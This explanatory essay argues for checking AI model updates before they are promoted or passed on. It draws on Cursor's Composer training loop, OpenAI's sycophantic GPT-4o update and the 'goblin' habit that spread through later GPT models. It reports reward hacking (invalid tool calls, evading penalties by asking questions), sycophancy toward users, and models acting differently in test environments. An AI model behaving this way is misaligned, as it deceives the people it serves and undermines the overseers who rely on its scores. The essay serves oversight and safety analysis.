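# Automatic transfer of improvements between AI models, and the case for checking them first

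## How one model's improvements reach another

In AI development, transfer means applying an improvement found in one model to another model, or to a later version of the same one. Developers have long done this by hand, for example by finding a change that makes a model better at programming and including it in the next release. Software now does a growing share of this work by training a changed model, scoring it, and putting it into service if the score went up. However, the score covers only what its designers chose to measure. A model that has become better at programming may also have become more likely to help with a dangerous request, and if nobody tests for that, both changes will carry over. A regression is the loss of something that used to work. A safety regression is a loss of safe behaviour compared with the previous version, and it is hidden when the tests in use do not show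 it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and rewards

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what should come next. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. Software compares the model's output with a target, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. An engineer can learn little about how the model will now behave by looking at the changed weights, so developers have to run tests to find out.

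Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model on ten thousand good replies to customers. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so it can disturb abilities that have nothing to do with customers. Quintin Pope, a researcher who studies how AI systems shape their successors, points to an early case at OpenAI, where fine-tuning GPT-3 on human feedback lowered its results on several public language tests. The engineers recovered much of the loss by mixing in training on the text GPT-3 had originally learned from.

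Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed target with a reward. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The source of the score, called the reward signal, may be a program that runs the model's code, a person's rating, or a second model acting as judge. It is a proxy for what the developers want and seldom matches it exactly, so the model can learn reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns the reward without doing the task.

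### Four routes from one model to another

A model can gain another model's improvements by training on its outputs. For example, a company might have a large model that is good at school mathematics write out a hundred thousand worked solutions, then train a small, cheap model to imitate them. Engineers call this distillation, and they call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. Improvements can also spread this way without anyone planning it. Pope thought GPT-4's training data probably contained text that GPT-3 had produced, because so many people had used GPT-3 by then.

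Developers can also reuse the training data or reward signal that worked for the first model. The second model then gets similar training but doesn't learn from the first model's answers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives an example from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and trains its own models for it. Cursor first used customers' reactions as a reward signal for Tab, its autocomplete model, and then applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. If a shared reward signal has a flaw, every model trained on it could learn to exploit that flaw.

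A more direct route is to copy the weights themselves. In the simplest case a developer takes another's finished model as a starting point: Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It is also possible to copy only the change. If *w* stands for a model's weights and *w′* for its weights after fine-tuning, the weight difference is

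*d* = *w′* − *w*

and a developer can add *d* to the weights of a newer version, provided that the two models have the same internal layout. A firm that fine-tuned last year's model on legal contracts might do this to avoid repeating the training on this year's. Merging is a close relative, in which the developer averages the weights of several fine-tuned models into one.

The last route doesn't change the model's weights. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act, such as by running programs or editing files, and many agents keep notes. For example, one agent might work out how to fix a test that fails every night and save the steps in a shared folder, where fifty other agents load them the next morning. Stored memories, written skills and standing prompts all spread this way, with no training and almost no delay. These still count as updates, because an update is any lasting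 change to a model or agent, whether in its weights, prompts, memories, skills or training recipe.

### An automated promotion pipeline

A changed model that has not yet replaced the current one is a candidate. Promotion is the decision that it does replace it, or that it becomes the starting point for the next round of training. A pipeline that automates this decision begins with a trigger, such as a fixed hour or a sufficient pile of new data. Training then produces a candidate, which the pipeline scores on a set of tests alongside the current version. A rule compares the scores. In its barest form it promotes the candidate if

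score(candidate) ≥ score(current) + *m*

where *m* is a margin that guards against luck. Any check that a candidate must pass before promotion is a gate, and the verifier is whatever supplies the evidence for it: a test, a program, another model or a person. After promotion, monitoring software watches how the new version performs in use, and if something looks wrong the pipeline can return to the earlier version, a step known as rollback.

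Cursor runs a loop of this kind, described by Jackson and colleagues. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's work with the current version of Composer. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, calculates how to adjust all the weights, and applies the changes. Because the new version may be worse "in unexpected ways", Cursor checks it for significant regressions with several suites of tests, including its own CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours. In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, the method raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%.

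It also produced two reward hacks. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example in which the call was invalid. A discarded example could never receive a negative reward, so training favoured invalid calls on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The second hack arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which was harder to notice because asking is often the right thing to do. The share of replies containing edits fell steeply until Cursor's monitoring detected the drop and the engineers changed the reward.

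People have to write the tests and the reward for such a pipeline. After that, a person may read the results before promotion, review the monitoring reports, or order a rollback. Software can also do each of these, and once the loop is running, an ordinary cycle needs nobody. Jackson and colleagues write that "we deploy the checkpoint" when the results are good, but they don't say whether a person approves each deployment. With a release every five hours, a person approving each one would make more than thirty decisions a week.

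A laboratory can also promote a candidate without releasing it publicly, by using it internally to write training data, grade other models or start the next training run. A review limited to products about to reach customers would miss these uses.

### How automated the work is in late 2026

Transferring improvements is close to routine work at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of AI research as a labour-intensive process aimed at integrating a new improvement into one of the company's core models. OpenAI announced there that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour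 days of agent work for every day of human work. Over the preceding six months, though, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI states that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published its own figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, at which an AI system finds a problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it with no person involved. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a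 task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work stood at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

These numbers call for some caution because a model helped measure how much of the work models do. Anthropic drew them from internal records such as Slack messages, and a Claude-based agent sorted about 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI also relied on an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded.

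Checking has become automated too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, and that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An online monitor examined every action before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system selected roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. At that scale, people can read only a small fraction of the record, so most of those involved in oversight decide what the monitors should look for.

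METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that humans still controlled the R&D process and AI served largely as a research assistant, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group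 says*.

Readers cannot fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might help other developers go faster. His reasoning is plausible, but the redactions leave the public dependent on what *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI R&D is keeping pace with it.

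None of these accounts reports a frontier laboratory deploying a model without human sign-off. OpenAI's statement and Anthropic's AL5 figure both suggest that humans do approve deployment. They provide much less information about smaller updates inside a laboratory, where one human decision to deploy may rest on hundreds of automated decisions that nobody reviewed separately. Some experimental agents already rewrite their own prompts or code and then judge the results themselves.

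### The argument for checking before transfer

One of the argument's three premises is that a transfer carries more than the measured gain. In Pope's example, a model cleans up its successor's training data by removing texts it judges implausible. If the model is slightly biased against some group of people, it will tend to keep hostile texts about them and discard favourable ones. The next model learns from the skewed data, becomes more biased, and cleans the data for the model after that. Nobody asked for the bias, and a check on whether the data had become more grammatical would show an improvement. In experiments, a student model has taken on its teacher's preferences even from data filtered to remove any sign of them. A better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or a more efficient architecture seems to Pope mostly "value neutral", while data shapes behaviour directly.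 On his account, the premise is therefore stronger for distillation and reused data than for transferred engineering.

Another premise is that the test used to select an improvement does not test the model's other qualities. Cursor tried to improve Composer 2.5's communication style and its judgment of how much effort a task deserves, and found that existing benchmarks did not measure these qualities well. Benchmarks that miss qualities a company is deliberately working on can also miss a loss it has not thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had scored well but turned out to flatter users.

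Selection can make matters worse when a pipeline tries many candidates. Suppose that each candidate has a measured gain and an unmeasured change in safety, that both vary around zero in bell curves, and that the correlation between them is *ρ*. The pipeline keeps the candidate with the largest gain. Its expected change in safety is

*ρ* × *σ* × *M*(*n*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the safety changes and *M*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.5 for ten candidates and 2.5 for a hundred. With no correlation, picking the winner does no harm on average. With a correlation of −0.3, the winner among ten has lost a little under half a standard deviation of safety, and the winner among a hundred has lost three quarters of one. The size and even the sign of *ρ* will differ from one kind of improvement to another, and a developer who measures only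 the gain has no way to estimate it.

The remaining premise is that a fault is harder to undo once other models descend from the faulty one. If engineers discover, a month after promotion, that a version gives unsafe medical advice, they can restore the old version within hours. But this doesn't fix a student model that has already trained on the faulty model's answers, or a newer model that received its weight difference, and it doesn't remove the notes that the faulty model's agents left in a shared folder. To find all of these, the engineers need a record of which models, data and updates each model descends from (its lineage), and then they have to retrain or clean whatever they find. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises a more distant version of the same worry. If models come to build their own successors, today's rare misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developers intend)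 could compound from one generation to the next. Anthropic treats this as one possibility among several, including that the models themselves find better ways of preventing it.

### Three objections

Checks cost money and take time. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, and a safety test that needs expert readers would face the same problem. Delay can also harm the training itself. Cursor's five-hour cycle keeps the data almost fully "on-policy", meaning that it comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues argue that older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A developer who waits may also lose ground to one who does not. Restricting work on one model does not necessarily leave its processors idle, however. When OpenAI tightened its controls on work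 with its Astra model in August 2026, the processors allotted to Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2% in a week, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the decline.

Another objection is that a gate can give false assurance. People relax once a candidate has passed, even though the gate covers only what it tested, under conditions that may not resemble real use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor said the company makes its training environments as close as possible to a user's computer, partly because a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two. The verifier may also share the candidate's blind spots if both come from the same family of models. Anthropic estimated in a retrospective analysis that its automated reviewer, itself a version of Claude, would have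 caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but the reviewer would still have approved about two thirds of them.

Other developers prefer to give a new version to a small share of users first, then widen the release if nothing goes wrong or roll it back if something does. They think real use is the better test, and that early faults do limited damage because few people encounter them. Jackson and colleagues make a related case for training on live use. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but customers trying to finish their work notice the cheating, so each attempted reward hack effectively becomes a bug report. This kind of monitoring revealed Composer's slide into asking clarifying questions. The approach works only if the fault shows up in what users do before anyone trains another model on the new version's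 output.

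## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too much. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains how the company built the update, what each review found, and why it decided to launch it.

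### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April announced better handling of saved memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Users complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) mentions someone who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic (post reproduced in *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, Live Science, 2025).

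Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two versions. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. However, OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase hadn't caused the problem, and the new prompt was only a stopgap. The company started a full rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday morning, and The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users would get it later that day.

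### How OpenAI built the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each one required new post-training, the stage that turns a model only able to continue text into an assistant. Engineers first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, so distillation is routine. They then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

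The balance between these signals affects what the model learns. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but a weighted sum is the simplest way to combine them:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here each *r* is the score from one signal and each *w* is its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, while a signal based on user ratings scores the flattering answer 4 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer is 1.6 points ahead overall. With equal weights of 0.5, the flattering answer is 0.5 points ahead, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

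OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into a single model, which the company evaluates for launch. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been discouraging sycophancy. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

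Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. This is compatible with the post-mortem if the new reward caused most of the problem. OpenAI could have separated the effects by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, but the post-mortem reports no such results, so it is uncertain how much of the problem came from combining the changes.

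### Why changes that pass separately can fail together

Changes that pass a test separately could still fail it when combined. Suppose a company won't release a model whose rate of flattery is more than 5 percentage points above the current model's. Its engineers test three changes separately, and each passes because it raises the rate by only 2 points. Together, the changes raise it by 6 points, so the combined model fails. The company will only find this out if it repeats the test on the combined model.

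The company could instead divide the limit by three and allow each change about 1.7 points. That would reject all three changes, even though any two would have been acceptable together. It would also miss cases where changes have a larger effect together than their separate tests would suggest. For example, memory might help a model work out what a person wants to hear, and a reward for thumbs-up ratings might teach it to say it. Testing the final combination avoids both problems and requires one more run of the test. Testing every combination is much harder, since ten optional changes can produce 1,024 models.

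OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but its launch tests did not cover sycophancy, so it had no limit on sycophancy for the model to exceed.

Small losses can also build up from one release to the next. If the company in the example compares each version only with the one before it, two updates that each add 4 points will both pass, and the resulting model's rate of flattery will be 8 points higher than the original's. Altman's remark about the "last couple of" updates suggests that GPT-4o may have drifted similarly. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, as well as with the current one, would reveal such drift.

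### What each review showed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers trained many versions of the update in slightly different ways. They picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety and tried those on users. The winner was known internally as HH. If users preferred the more flattering versions, choosing the most popular one could itself have favoured flattery.

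The offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to test mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI reports that the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch. These mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm, and they included high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. The post-mortem gives no safety scores for this update, but HH presumably passed the safety checks, since OpenAI runs them before it tries a model on users.

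An A/B test gives a small number of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the current one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The test users seemed to like HH, and four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to come back every day. However, OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to get such ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers have become less honest. The A/B test was therefore weak evidence that the new reward had improved the model.

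OpenAI's staff also talk to each new model before launch, in what they call a "vibe check". Some of the expert testers thought that HH felt slightly off. According to the post-mortem, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if those discussions never became part of the formal review.

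OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy using existing ideas. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already had a section against it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, including emotional reliance on the model, but the company hadn't yet added that work to its launch process. Running a fixed set of prompts through the old and new versions and scoring the replies for flattery would probably have cost little compared with training the update.

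### The decision to launch

Some testers disliked the update, but it had good test scores and favourable user data. OpenAI launched it because of the user data, and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision to release the update is easier to criticise now that the outcome is known. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If this happened with most releases, letting any tester block a launch would have stopped many good updates. The testers' doubts were also harder to measure than the number of users who returned the next day.

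OpenAI could have delayed the launch long enough to investigate the complaint. The testers could have written down the kinds of conversation in which HH seemed wrong, and other people could have compared replies from the old and new versions without knowing which was which. If they had found no difference, the company would have lost perhaps a few days. Any difference would have given it a measurement to weigh against the A/B test results. When experts can recognise a fault that existing tests don't measure, a delay like this is a reasonable compromise between ignoring them and giving them a veto.

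### Would gradual release and rollback have been enough?

The incident gives some support to developers who would rather release quickly and correct mistakes afterwards. OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of completing the rollout, and the episode lasted about five days. Automated monitoring can also catch problems. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing an update to its o4-mini model, less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring software had detected more flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's replies.

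Even in five days, the update could have reached a large number of people. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company didn't report how many of them used HH, but if only one in five opened ChatGPT before the rollback, that would have been 100 million people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 350,000 people among 500 million users. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but it suggests how many vulnerable people a faulty update could reach. A small A/B test would include few of them, and their experiences would have almost no effect on the average rating. By May 2026, when OpenAI again replaced the default model, ChatGPT had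 more than 900 million weekly users, according to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*.

A slower rollout would have helped. If OpenAI had given HH to 1% of its users for a week, about 5 million people would have tried it, probably enough to produce the same complaints. But the company would have had to take those complaints seriously while its own measures of satisfaction and use were still favourable. Its A/B test of HH had already been a gradual release in one sense, and the results had encouraged it to continue.

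Rollback also depends on having a good version to return to. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which employees called GG, and described its behaviour as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI chose it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG had been in use for about a month by then. A milder fault can last longer because users are less likely to notice it or complain.

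OpenAI could also miss more serious harm, because its investigators looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. The article doesn't attribute these cases to HH. Altman had received puzzling emails from users about their conversations as early as March, before HH was released, so withdrawing HH could not have dealt with the problem.

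### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launch and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user data looked good. It said it would give spot checks more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early in an "alpha" phase. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations.

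OpenAI had introduced the sycophancy tests by August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI now measured sycophancy in early A/B tests as well. In a random sample of real replies, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. These are substantial improvements by OpenAI's own measures, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, and it doesn't say whether the same grader produced the test results. If it did, the model may partly have learned to score well with the grader, much as HH had learned to please users who pressed the thumbs-up button.

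Later in August 2025, OpenAI also applied the check to a smaller update, which made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous personality. It gave no figures, but it had at least measured the most obvious risk of the change.

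There is less evidence about whether such results can stop a launch. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. By September 2026, OpenAI had also described an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. None of these documents specifies a level of sycophancy that would prevent a release. OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 don't mention an opt-in alpha phase, although the company could have run one without recording it there.

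OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about communication. In its June 2025 notes on an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode, it warned of occasional dips in audio quality and rare unintended sounds. In its notes on the everyday "Instant" models in February, March and May 2026, it described improvements in style and quality but listed no known weaknesses in the models' behaviour. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered three of one model's thinking-time settings, two deliberately and one by accident. The notes contain no entry for that date, and OpenAI disclosed the changes in an entry from 4 February.

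OpenAI didn't promise in the post-mortem to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, although it had said in its first statement that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company still had a commercial reason to favour a model that people enjoyed talking to. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users before the end of the year.

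## The goblin habit in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but a much milder fault stayed in its models for at least five months, from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, increasingly often with successive releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward the company designed for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. The habit then spread to responses for users who had never chosen Nerdy, and to a later model that never offered it.

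### The first signs

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check for both words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, but a rise from four replies in 100,000 to eleven, for example, would be a 175% increase. The company didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

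The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *the goblins came back to haunt us*. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI began a second analysis, which led to the Nerdy personality.

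GPT-5.5 followed in April. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the habit immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. Outsiders found the instruction in one of the Codex files that OpenAI publishes on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, the file appeared to contain the model's entire system prompt for coding. On 28 April, Willison quoted the instruction, which told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

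### Finding the cause

In its second analysis, OpenAI looked at which personality users had chosen. The system prompt for the Nerdy personality described a playful mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. But a third of the mentions came from outside Nerdy.

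OpenAI suspected a fault in training because the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next, though a prompt that asks for playful language might also produce more goblins without any such fault. Its researchers used Codex to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because it gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

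That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by replacing the creature in an answer with another metaphor and scoring it again, but it didn't report such a test. It also didn't say in its account whether people or another model gave the scores. Before OpenAI published its explanation, some outsiders had guessed that a few human raters loved goblins.

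### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but all of ChatGPT's personalities can run on the same weights, so training one can change the others. To see whether this had happened, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 1% to 10%, the rate without it might have gone from 0.01% to 0.1%. This is good evidence that the habit spread, though retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test.

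OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit into later models. Training rewards playful answers, some of which contain creature words, so the model uses those words more often in the answers it writes during training. OpenAI reuses some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to use the words even without the Nerdy prompt. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit.

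It is less clear how far the habit spread among ordinary users. Learn AI Repeat's newsletter article *chatgpt goblins* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under "Quirky", 265% under "Friendly" and 64% under the default personality. These figures don't appear in the text of OpenAI's account, so they may be unreliable. If they are right, the habit spread mostly to personalities with a similar style, and the default personality changed far less than Nerdy did.

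Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the habit in two small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned the models to use the word "goblin" under one system prompt, then counted how often it appeared under that prompt and under others. When they trained the larger model with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it used the word in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. After training with a prompt called "Playful Mentor", which sounds much like Nerdy, the habit was far more confined to the training prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

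Earlier training on a harmless habit could weaken this containment and let a worse habit spread more widely. In one experiment, the researchers first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then trained it under other prompts to praise users' solutions. They measured sycophancy by how often the model confirmed wrong solutions. Without the goblin training, this rate was 20.7 points higher under the training prompt than elsewhere. With the goblin training, it was only 7.4 points higher.

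These results suggest that reusing Nerdy's outputs in general training may have mattered more than the Nerdy reward alone. They are only weak evidence about OpenAI's models, which are much larger and learned the habit through reinforcement learning, whereas Zhao and colleagues taught it directly with example answers.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model's reasoning version. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

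A simple model shows why removing a reward may not end the habit it created. Let *h*ₙ be the rate of goblin mentions in one model and *h*ₙ₊₁ the rate in the next:

*h*ₙ₊₁ = *r* + *k* × *h*ₙ

Here *r* is what the reward adds directly, and *k* is the share of the old habit that passes on through reused outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current model mentions goblins 100 times in a million replies and *k* is 0.6. If the company removes the reward, *r* falls to zero, but the next three models will still mention goblins 60, 36 and about 22 times. If *k* were above 1, the habit would keep growing even without the reward. Filtering the data lowers *k*, which is why OpenAI needed to filter the data as well as remove the reward. We can't tell from GPT-5.5's increase whether *k* was above 1, because the reward may still have been active for part of its training.

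Filtering by word has limits. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so deleting every example that mentioned an animal would have thrown away good data. A filter can also miss the same whimsical style when none of the listed words appear, and experiments have shown that some traits can pass through data with no visible trace of them.

The instruction in Codex didn't remove the habit from GPT-5.5's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wanted the model to mention creatures again. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Arena, a site where people compare models, had no such instruction and could plot the creature words across successive GPT models. If another developer trained a student model on GPT-5.5's answers without the instruction, the student could pick up the habit too. OpenAI's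 account ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show how well the filtering worked on a model trained afterwards.

### Harder habits to trace

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had records of which personality had produced each reply, how the reward had scored answers during training, and what was in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also had a word to search for. *the goblins are the paperclips*, another LessWrong post, argues that people noticed this side effect only because it was a single noun. Other side effects might change how often a model uses its tools or how confident it sounds. The post concludes that the effects of rewards probably spread like this much more often than anyone notices. That is plausible, but one case noticed because it was conspicuous can't show how common the others are.

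Even the goblin habit was easy to miss in a short test. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of asking GPT models simple one-off questions, none of which produced a mention of goblins. OpenAI had the advantage of counting words across ChatGPT's real traffic.

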